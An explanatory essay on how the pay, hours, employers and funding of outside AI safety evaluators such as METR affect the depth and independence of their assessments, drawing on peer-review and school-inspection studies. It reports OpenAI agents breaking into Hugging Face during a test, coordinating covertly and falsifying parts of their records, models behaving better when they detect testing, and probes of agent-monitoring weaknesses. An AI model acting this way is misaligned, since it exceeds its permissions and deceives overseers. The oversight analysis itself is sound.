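# How the employment terms and funding of independent AI safety evaluators affect their assessments

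## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and on what terms?

Outside evaluation of artificial intelligence means that people who do not work for an AI company test its models or examine its safety practices. They mainly evaluate the frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), which build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies also test their own models, but outside evaluators can bring specialist knowledge and try tests that the company's staff would not have thought of. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from late September 2026, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, estimated that there were a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. No law at that time required companies to give them access, so each evaluator worked on whatever terms it could negotiate.

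Some outside evaluators of AI systems draw a full-time salary from a charity, some work for firms paid by the company under review, and some read safety reports unpaid in their spare time. Do full-time, salaried evaluators with no other job examine systems more thoroughly and judge them more independently than part-timers or volunteers? And are evaluators more lenient toward an industry that funds them?

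### What an evaluation consists of

In a capability test, the evaluator gives a model questions or tasks to find out what it can do, for instance whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model in this way before its public release. NPR reported that the two had agreed on five business days but SecureBio got four. It narrowed the scope of the test to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

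A review of a risk report deals mostly with documents. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the argument. In May, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) reviewed one section of such a report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR read the section alongside non-public material and objected that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

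An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises trying to work out for themselves what the agents had done.

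Testing a finished model from the outside is getting less informative because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also cites a post by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, arguing that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests, before it is released. Both problems lead evaluators to ask for access inside the company, to its training runs and staff.

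### The pledges of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's but are employed by another body. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company would "do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

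Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded partner and conceded that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic itself will pay Accenture. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that government money or pooled funding would be better. In pooled funding, many payers contribute and a body that none of them controls distributes the money.

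Amodei cited banking, where regulators place supervisors among a bank's staff, as a precedent for embedding evaluators. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their employment, because a bank examiner answers to the regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Experts raised this last point as a concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

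Arrangements for outside evaluation have developed quickly. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic. OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, though safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, so terms that companies improvised within a few weeks could become law.

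### The kinds of evaluator

Seven kinds of evaluator are at work, and several of the examples below have changed their form or their name.

| Kind | Current example | Present form | How the people work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with salaried staff | METR | Independent nonprofit; began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center | Employees, with some contractors |
| Commercial evaluator | Vals AI | Private company that benchmarks models on tasks from fields such as law and finance | Employees |
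| Consultancy | Faculty | Accenture's specialist AI business; once an independent company | Salaried consultants on assignment to a client |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Part of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the AI Safety Institute until 2025 | Public employees |
| Paid part-time expert | Ryan Greenblatt, in the Hugging Face investigation | Individual on contract to METR, then on Redwood Research's staff | A few days on one case |
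| Expert panel | Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Individuals whom a nonprofit brings together to grade companies | Alongside their main jobs |
| Volunteer researcher | Readers who post critiques of companies' risk reports online | None | Unpaid, in spare time, mostly from public documents |

People move between the categories in these rows. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that it had moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time roles. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on contract in August, is now listed among the technical staff on METR's website. Qualified people are also scarce. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said that it struggled to hire enough researchers even when it had the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier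 AI systems?*

### Five variables behind one word

"Professional" evaluators, in ordinary talk, are salaried, full-time and independent all at once. That bundle holds five separate variables:

- whether the person receives pay for the work;
- how many hours the person gives to it;
- whether the person has other employers, clients or financial interests;
- who employs the person;
- who funds that employer.

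Exclusivity, a rule that an evaluator hold no other job, client or interest that could affect the assessment, concerns only the third of these.

A Faculty consultant might spend her whole working week evaluating Anthropic's models, with a salary, no side job and an employer other than Anthropic. Her own employment terms would raise little concern about her independence. But Anthropic pays her employer for the evaluation, and NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in large companies.

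Suppose a volunteer reviews Anthropic's risk reports at weekends. Nobody pays him or funds his work, so no client can pressure him. But he used to work at Anthropic and kept his shares, so he would lose money if he wrote a damning review and it were widely believed. This case is hypothetical, but real ones should become easier to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to offer shares to the public.

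Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria would exclude the volunteer, but it is less clear whether they would exclude the consultant. A firm as large as Accenture might take Anthropic's fee without depending on it, while a start-up with ten employees and Anthropic as its one big customer could not.

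A METR employee and a Faculty consultant working at Anthropic have similar pay and employment terms, but their employers are funded differently. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies. Comparing their work would come close to isolating the effect of funding, although Anthropic also gives METR wider access than its other partners. Volunteers differ from METR's staff in pay, hours, employer and access, so if the staff's evaluations turned out to be more thorough, the difference couldn't be attributed to salary alone.

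### Depth, independence and capture

Depth is how far an assessment goes beyond the company's own account. It is the easiest of the three to observe, because a good report lists the evidence its writers examined, the tests they ran themselves and the claims they checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for depth. Towards the bottom, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At the top, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they rated the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

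According to The Decoder, METR says that incident investigators should be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Readers can check a published investigation against this list. Time on site is a weaker sign of how thorough an investigation was, because six days with full transcripts may yield more than six weeks without them.

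Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without loss if they displease the company. Part of it is visible in contracts, which settle who picks the tests, who approves publication and what the company may redact. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors ask for time to fix findings before publication. The rest becomes visible only after an unwelcome finding, when the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator with good reason to fear losing its next contract is only partly independent, even if its current contract is generous.

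Capture is an overseer's lasting bias toward the interests of the industry it oversees, with or without corrupt intent. Evidence of capture would be a pattern of verdicts consistently more favourable than those of a second assessor who saw the same evidence, or more favourable to companies with which the evaluator has ties. A single favourable report does not prove capture, since the model may be safe. Other fields look for such patterns with back-checks, which are unannounced second assessments of a sample of cases. AI evaluation has few organisations and no common rules for what a report must contain, so there is little material for such comparisons.

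Formally independent evaluators can also be captured. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. After years among the same colleagues, an evaluator who is free to publish anything may still take the industry's assumptions for granted.

### Strictness and accuracy

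The strictest evaluator is not necessarily the most accurate. Strictness is how much an evaluator demands before accepting a claim of safety, while accuracy is how often its verdicts are true. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development by itself in key fields. The review looks tough if judged by its objections and soft if judged by its verdict, but neither shows whether the risk was actually low.

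An evaluator can be stricter without being more accurate. Suppose a company makes 100 safety claims, of which 10 are false. A strict evaluator rejects 40 claims, including all 10 false ones, so it makes 30 errors, all of them false alarms. A lenient evaluator rejects 10 claims, of which 8 are false, so it makes four errors: two false alarms and two misses. Strictness is still the better policy here if a miss does more than 14 times the damage of a false alarm, which may well be true of catastrophic risks.

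A study that finds company-paid evaluators accept more claims measures only how strict they are. To find out whether they are also wrong more often, researchers have to establish which claims were false, either by rechecking them or by waiting to see what happens.

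## Do full-time teams examine AI systems more deeply than part-time or volunteer reviewers?

Evaluators have to learn how a company's system works before they can check its safety claims. To test the software that monitors a company's AI agents, for example, an evaluator first has to find out which agents run where, what the logs record, and which engineer can explain gaps in them. A full-time evaluator still has weeks left after that, while an expert who gives a day or two may have to stop before she understands enough to notice a problem.

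### The cost of learning a system

Suppose *n* reviewers each work *h* hours, and each needs *L* hours to learn the system. This leaves *n* × (*h* − *L*) hours for new findings, or zero if *h* is less than *L*.

In a hypothetical comparison, six people who each work 40 hours a week for 17 weeks put in 4,080 hours. If each needs 80 hours of learning before producing findings, the team has 3,600 hours left. Twenty experts who give 10 hours each put in 200 hours, and none of them finishes learning. Even 408 such experts, who would match the full-time team's 4,080 hours, would have no time left for findings.

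When a task takes only 5 hours to learn, the same twenty experts have 100 useful hours and can give twenty separate judgements. The full-time team would have far more hours than the task needs but could give only six judgements.

The formula is crude because people learn gradually, and a newcomer sometimes notices within an hour what insiders have stopped seeing. Learning time also varies between reviewers. A virologist who asks a model about procedures she carries out every week already knows most of what she needs to, and a reviewer who receives a well-organised file of evidence needs less time than one who has to assemble it.

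The formula does not include salary, so an unpaid researcher with 17 free weeks and the same access should do as well as a paid one, though few people can afford to work for four months without pay. A permanent job also lets an evaluator build on earlier reviews of the same company. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026, it drew on material from its March review of a different report, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

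### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted versions of its drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised that report during the review, so METR reviewed both versions.

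METR's May 2026 review is the most useful for judging depth, because METR itemised its objections and usually said where each one came from. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that this was enough to call the risk low.

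According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, a small team began work on 6 March, when Anthropic sent it non-public material. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, just over seven weeks after it began. One version assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other took into account the corrections that Anthropic was expected to make.

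METR rated an objection "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim, and "critical" if it was likely to overturn the conclusion. The main objections were these:

| Objection | METR's rating | What METR drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not argue for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Anthropic's public report |
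| AI could speed up research enormously before it automated all of it | Significant | Anthropic's public report |
| The lowest answer on offer covered every probability below 50% | Significant | The questionnaire, which Anthropic shared privately |
| Staff may be poor judges of how much AI affects their work | Significant | METR's own earlier trials with software developers |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" | Significant; removed from the updated version | Private correspondence |
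| Going back to five respondents may have pushed their answers towards low risk | Minor | Anthropic's published account of the model, plus private summaries |
| The survey's title and wording may have had the same effect | Minor | The questionnaire |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Anthropic's public report |

A careful volunteer could have raised about half of these objections from published documents, including two that METR rated significant. Both of those concern gaps in reasoning, which a reader can find without inside information. Anyone could also read that five people had changed or clarified their answers, but METR discovered the miscounted answer only through correspondence, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

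METR did not give any objection the top rating. It explained that without outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and would have rated some objections critical if the reply had been inadequate. Part of that evidence was METR's own measurements of the length of software tasks that Anthropic's models could complete, which it had made earlier for other purposes. Reviewers assembled for a single report have no such earlier measurements to draw on, however many hours they work.

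METR's full-time staff also lacked expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, so they did not look closely into whether AI research would be automated before research in those fields, though they thought it likely.

#### Two reviews of one report

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators.

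METR gave far more attention to the section on automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of METR's larger inquiry into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The reviewers saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. They agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. This was a sharper disagreement than any in the May review, in which METR criticized the evidence but accepted the main claims.

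The larger inquiry lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. No one could have made this estimate from Anthropic's public documents alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed the company's researchers.

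Some of the evidence was still weak. The growth figure rests on Anthropic's own version of a public capability index. METR also reported that staff using the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews, a kind of self-assessment METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on in May. An evaluator's eleven weeks inside a company do not make its employees better judges of their own productivity. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, respondents typically reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR warned that there were reasons to doubt even that.

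METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) probably went deeper than any of METR's earlier reviews, but readers have to take more of it on trust. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, although it let them state their main conclusions about risk freely. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid helping competitors go faster.

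### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of OpenAI's agents was much shorter, though it grew from one visit to three. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July 2026. They raised questions in a first report about how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. After they pointed out in a second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, eleven days before publication.

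Three investigators working eight hours a day for six days would have spent 144 hours on the premises, fewer than the 200 hours of the twenty experts in the invented example. The investigators must have worked more than 144 hours in all, since they also wrote two reports between visits. They differed from the expert panel in how they divided the time, with about 48 hours on site for each investigator and 10 hours for each expert.

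The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly in the agents' messages, and the investigators at first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they discovered that it was a name, usually that of an agent that assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to it. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, METR might have published an inaccurate account of which agents were organising the others.

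The material was also far too much for three people. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten minutes on each transcript would have taken about 217 hours. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". The datasets were missing a small part of the communication by OpenAI's agents, and those agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

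Full-time work helped the investigators, but so did OpenAI's support. The company gave them unusually fast access to its models for the analysis, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. A volunteer with six free days and only the public statements could not have done even a smaller version of the same inquiry. OpenAI also decided what the investigators would examine. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for repair.

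### Short assignments by full-time staff

Other METR assignments suggest that deep work does not always take months. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees looked for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October, it published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. METR says that each test found new vulnerabilities. At 40 hours a week, the tests would have taken 120 and 240 hours of work. That is close to the 200 hours that twenty experts would provide at ten hours each, but each tester would still have 40 hours left after spending 80 on learning.

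A full-time team can also cover several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR spent four weeks assessing the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Covering all four allows comparisons that an evaluator stationed at one company cannot make, but leaves less time for each.

Outside assessors can sometimes examine a system more deeply by reviewing an experiment than by repeating it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have run such an experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors instead spent several weeks examining the method and results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some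 recommendations from the reviewers, who included METR, and published its reasons for declining others.

### What part-time experts do

To test whether ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help someone cause biological harm, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of each model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts made up their own scenarios, worked through them from beginning to end with the model, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. They also noted where the model gave concrete help with a particular step and where it only summarised. OpenAI collected the answers in surveys and used them as one factor in deciding whether to release the models.

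This work needs little learning in the formula's sense, because the experts already know biology and don't have to understand OpenAI's internal systems. It also gives them little chance to go beyond the company's account, since OpenAI supplies the model, designs the survey and summarises the answers in its own publication. An expert could discover that the model gives dangerous advice, but she could not learn from a survey that the company had left out an unfavourable test.

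OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment does not depend on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI's account of these terms includes no minimum number of hours and no rule about other clients or shares in AI companies. The same terms cover organisations and individual experts, so the experts' employment would not by itself make them more or less free to publish than a salaried team.

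Reviewers for the AI Safety Index assess companies from written evidence, without testing models or inspecting internal files. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collects this evidence from companies' public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. The reviewers, mostly academics and people from other nonprofits, read it and give each company a letter grade in several areas, with reasons. Because the institute's staff gather the evidence, reviewers with other jobs can do the grading in their spare time.

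Two international bodies also rely on experts who keep their main jobs, but neither exists mainly to test particular models. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together more than 100 experts to summarise published research. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel, also to synthesise existing research. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, a rule that is meant to bring in different outlooks and would make little sense for a team of investigators.

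Among part-time reviewers, the European Union's scientific panel comes closest to evaluating AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, its members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and each must publish a declaration of interests. These rules are strict for people who may spend most of their week on other work. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk. The European Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and can demand technical access for that purpose, including source code. A part-time expert could therefore have access that a full-time evaluator has to negotiate for.

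### Volunteers and uninvited researchers

Some researchers test models without asking permission. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised from its training data. They informed OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Google DeepMind and several universities employed the researchers, but OpenAI did not pay them, choose them or set their task.

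The cost of that study gives a reason to question whether examining a system deeply requires long access. Anyone with an account may find a flaw that shows up in a model's answers, and the company's permission adds little. But outsiders can't test for flaws in an internal survey or a monitoring system.

Uninvited researchers also take legal risks that METR's staff largely avoid by signing agreements. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of use prohibit many of the methods safety researchers need. Companies can close researchers' accounts, and researchers also fear lawsuits. The paper proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and that they protect these researchers' accounts. Without such promises, a researcher who has no employer's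 lawyers to defend her has good reason to avoid the riskiest tests. Her findings may then look shallow even if she had the skill and time to run those tests.

### Can the effect of full-time work be isolated?

In work published so far, full-time evaluators have examined more internal evidence, checked more claims and found more specific errors than part-time experts. Their employment terms probably account for only some of the difference, because companies also gave them more material to examine and different tasks, such as investigating an incident rather than scoring biology scenarios.

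METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report are the closest to a controlled comparison, with employment held constant. The nonprofit used its own staff both times and examined the company's report within three weeks of publishing its first review. One review was lightweight and relied on a single document, while the other drew on an 11-week inquiry. The subjects differed, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that full-time employment at a respected evaluator doesn't guarantee a deep assessment.

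METR's list of assessments also illustrates the importance of access. The three entries marked as having no company involvement are all tests of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Both companies publish the weights of many of their models, so METR could run tests without permission. None of the three is a review of a company's internal case for safety. METR had the same staff on the same terms for this work, but it could examine only what was public.

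The three investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry worked on different employment terms. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was on contract, and the other two were METR employees. They published a joint report, so readers cannot tell whose work went deepest. Still, the arrangement suggests that someone brought in for one case can contribute to demanding work if they have the same access as their colleagues and enough consecutive days.

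Two further differences would bias a simple comparison in favour of full-time staff. Organisations such as METR choose whom they hire, so better work may come from more able people who would have done just as well on a long contract. Their work is also easier to see, because METR publishes its objections individually, while OpenAI summarises its experts' answers, so a sharp comment in a survey may never be published.

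A deep examination probably requires both uninterrupted time and access. An expert with ten hours could have done little with 1,300 transcripts, and METR's team could have worked on the May review all year without finding the miscounted answer if Anthropic had not sent the details. Nobody has given full-time and part-time reviewers the same AI system, evidence and question, so the size of the effect of employment alone is unknown.

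### Tasks that favour many reviewers

Some questions are better answered by collecting separate opinions than by long study. Suppose several experts each estimate how much a model would help a novice, with a random error of typical size *σ*. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging six estimates cuts the typical error to 41% of a single expert's, and averaging twenty cuts it to 22%.

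Correlated errors remove much of the gain from averaging. If the errors of twenty experts from different institutions correlate at 0.3, their average still has 58% of a single expert's error. Six colleagues who have shared an office for four months may well think alike, and if their errors correlate at 0.6, their average has 82%. These correlations are invented, but they illustrate why a company that wants a range of opinions should ask people who haven't discussed the question rather than add a seventh member to a close-knit team.

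A larger group of reviewers is more likely to find a given flaw in a public model. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of them does is 47% with six reviewers and 88% with twenty. Adding reviewers doesn't help when none of them could find the flaw, either because it lies in files they can't open or because it takes 80 hours to recognise and none of them has that much time.

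Breadth of knowledge matters most when a claim spans several fields. METR's staff could not say with confidence whether AI research would be automated before research on biological weapons or cyberattacks. They might have learned more from a few days with a virologist and a security specialist than from another month of their own work. Breadth is just as important for summarizing research across many disciplines and for grading companies on topics from security to governance.

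Evaluators can have full-time staff gather the evidence and part-time experts judge it, much as the Future of Life Institute does for its index. This saves the experts most of the time they would need to learn the material, but it also makes their errors more alike because they all read the same evidence. If the staff miss an important document, all the grades will be wrong in the same direction.

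## What do other fields show about salaried, contracted and unpaid assessors?

Researchers have studied assessors' working terms more closely in academic publishing, school inspection and food safety than in AI. The United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq add a case in which two successive bodies employed their inspectors differently. None of these comparisons varies salary alone:

| Assessors | What differed | What stayed much the same |
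|---|---|---|
| Journal referees | The offer of a small payment; in one experiment, also the deadline and publicity | The task and the referees' main jobs |
| School inspectors in England | Hours, other jobs and type of contract | The body that assigns and pays them |
| UN weapons inspectors in Iraq | Who employed and paid them, along with the leadership | The country and the weapons they were looking for |
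| Food-safety inspectors | The order and length of the day's visits | The job itself |

### Paying journal referees

Journal editors usually ask a few experts to judge a paper before publishing it. Most of these referees are unpaid and do the work alongside their main jobs, much like the volunteers who read AI companies' risk reports.

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor, 2014) describes an experiment in which the economists randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a report and another had four. A third also had four weeks, and could earn $100 by meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

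Shortening the deadline made referees considerably faster at no cost to the journal. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, found that a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days. Publicity had a smaller effect overall but worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of the three measures had much effect on how many referees agreed to review or on the quality of their reports.

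Cotton and colleagues then tested a larger sum at a medical journal, *Critical Care Medicine*, between September 2023 and March 2024. Every two weeks, the journal switched between offering everyone it invited to review an original research paper $250 for a completed review and offering no payment. It sent 715 invitations for 131 manuscripts.

| | No offer | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
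| Accepted | 144 (48%) | 218 (53%) |
| Completed | 127 (42%) | 206 (50%) |
| Median time taken | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality mark out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptances could easily be due to chance. The difference in completed reviews is less likely to be, but the confidence interval barely excludes no effect. The odds of completing a review were 1.36 times as high with the offer (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.84). Part of the gain came after referees accepted, since about 12% of the unpaid referees who accepted never delivered a review, compared with 6% of those with an offer.

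Paying referees was an expensive way to get more reviews. Those offered payment completed 206 reviews, but would have completed about 175 at the same rate as unpaid referees. At $250 each, the 206 reviews cost $51,500, or roughly $1,650 for each additional review. Cotton and colleagues estimated that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

The two identical medians are weaker evidence about quality than they appear. Editors rated only 205 of the 333 reports, according to the published version of the trial, *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025). Three of the five people who wrote up the trial also held editorial posts at the journal at the time. An editor may also give a high rating to a report that missed a serious error. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to plant errors in manuscripts and count how many each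 group caught.

Paying referees seems to have sped up reviews far more at a third journal, *Biology Open*. Referees who received $284 took 4.6 business days and unpaid ones took 38 days, according to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. A similar fee saved one day at *Critical Care Medicine*, so the money alone probably does not explain the faster reviews at *Biology Open*.

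### Does payment displace the wish to do good work?

Some people object to paying reviewers because they think money displaces intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake or out of duty. A referee who sees reviewing as a service to her field may happily spend a Sunday on it. Once the journal offers $250, she may start to see it as a job and notice that she earns more per hour elsewhere. She might then decline, or do only $250 worth of work. She might also refuse to review unpaid if the payments stop.

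Acceptances at *Critical Care Medicine* were five percentage points higher with the offer of money, whereas they should have been lower if this effect were strong. If each invitation is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points lower to 12 points higher, so a large drop in willingness is unlikely. Editors also saw no fall in quality. Chetty and his colleagues found no lasting effect. After the payments ended, referees who had been offered cash were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline.

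Some evidence supports a weaker claim, that money does not sway many experts. Nearly half of the people *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 for a review declined, and tenured professors at the economics journal cared more about having their turnaround times published. But an offer of money can fail to attract experts without reducing their motivation.

Neither experiment can show what happens when evaluation becomes a career, because the referees already had salaries and the payments were small and temporary. A full-time post could attract people who care less about the work than volunteers do, but it could equally attract people who care a great deal and can't afford to do it unpaid. Comparing OpenAI's paid outside assessors with those who decline its payments would be a poor test, because the assessors choose whether to take the money and those who refuse it may differ in other ways.

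### Permanent and freelance school inspectors

Ofsted, the government inspectorate for schools in England, uses two kinds of inspector. Her Majesty's Inspectors (HMIs) are salaried civil servants in permanent posts, most of them full-time, with no other employer. Ofsted Inspectors (OIs) are freelancers, and many also have jobs in education, often as school leaders. An OI earned £535 a day for leading an inspection, according to FFT Education Datalab's *How do Ofsted inspection judgements vary between OIs and HMIs* (2023). Because Ofsted pays both groups and neither takes a fee from the school, comparing them helps separate the effects of an assessor's hours and other jobs from the effects of who funds the assessment.

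*FAQs for Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (University of Southampton, 2023) reports that 44% of primary-school inspections in England led by Her Majesty's Inspectors, who are salaried, ended in one of the two lowest grades, "requires improvement" or "inadequate". The figure was 32% for inspections led by Ofsted Inspectors, who are contracted. Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims studied inspections from September 2011 to August 2019. Their main analysis covered 22,754 primary-school inspections by 983 inspectors and 5,024 secondary-school inspections by 586 inspectors.

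But Ofsted doesn't assign inspectors to schools at random. HMIs led more inspections of schools with poor exam results and schools that Ofsted had last judged inadequate. They also led more visits to outstanding schools, which were exempt from routine inspection at the time, so Ofsted inspected them mainly after a complaint or a warning sign.

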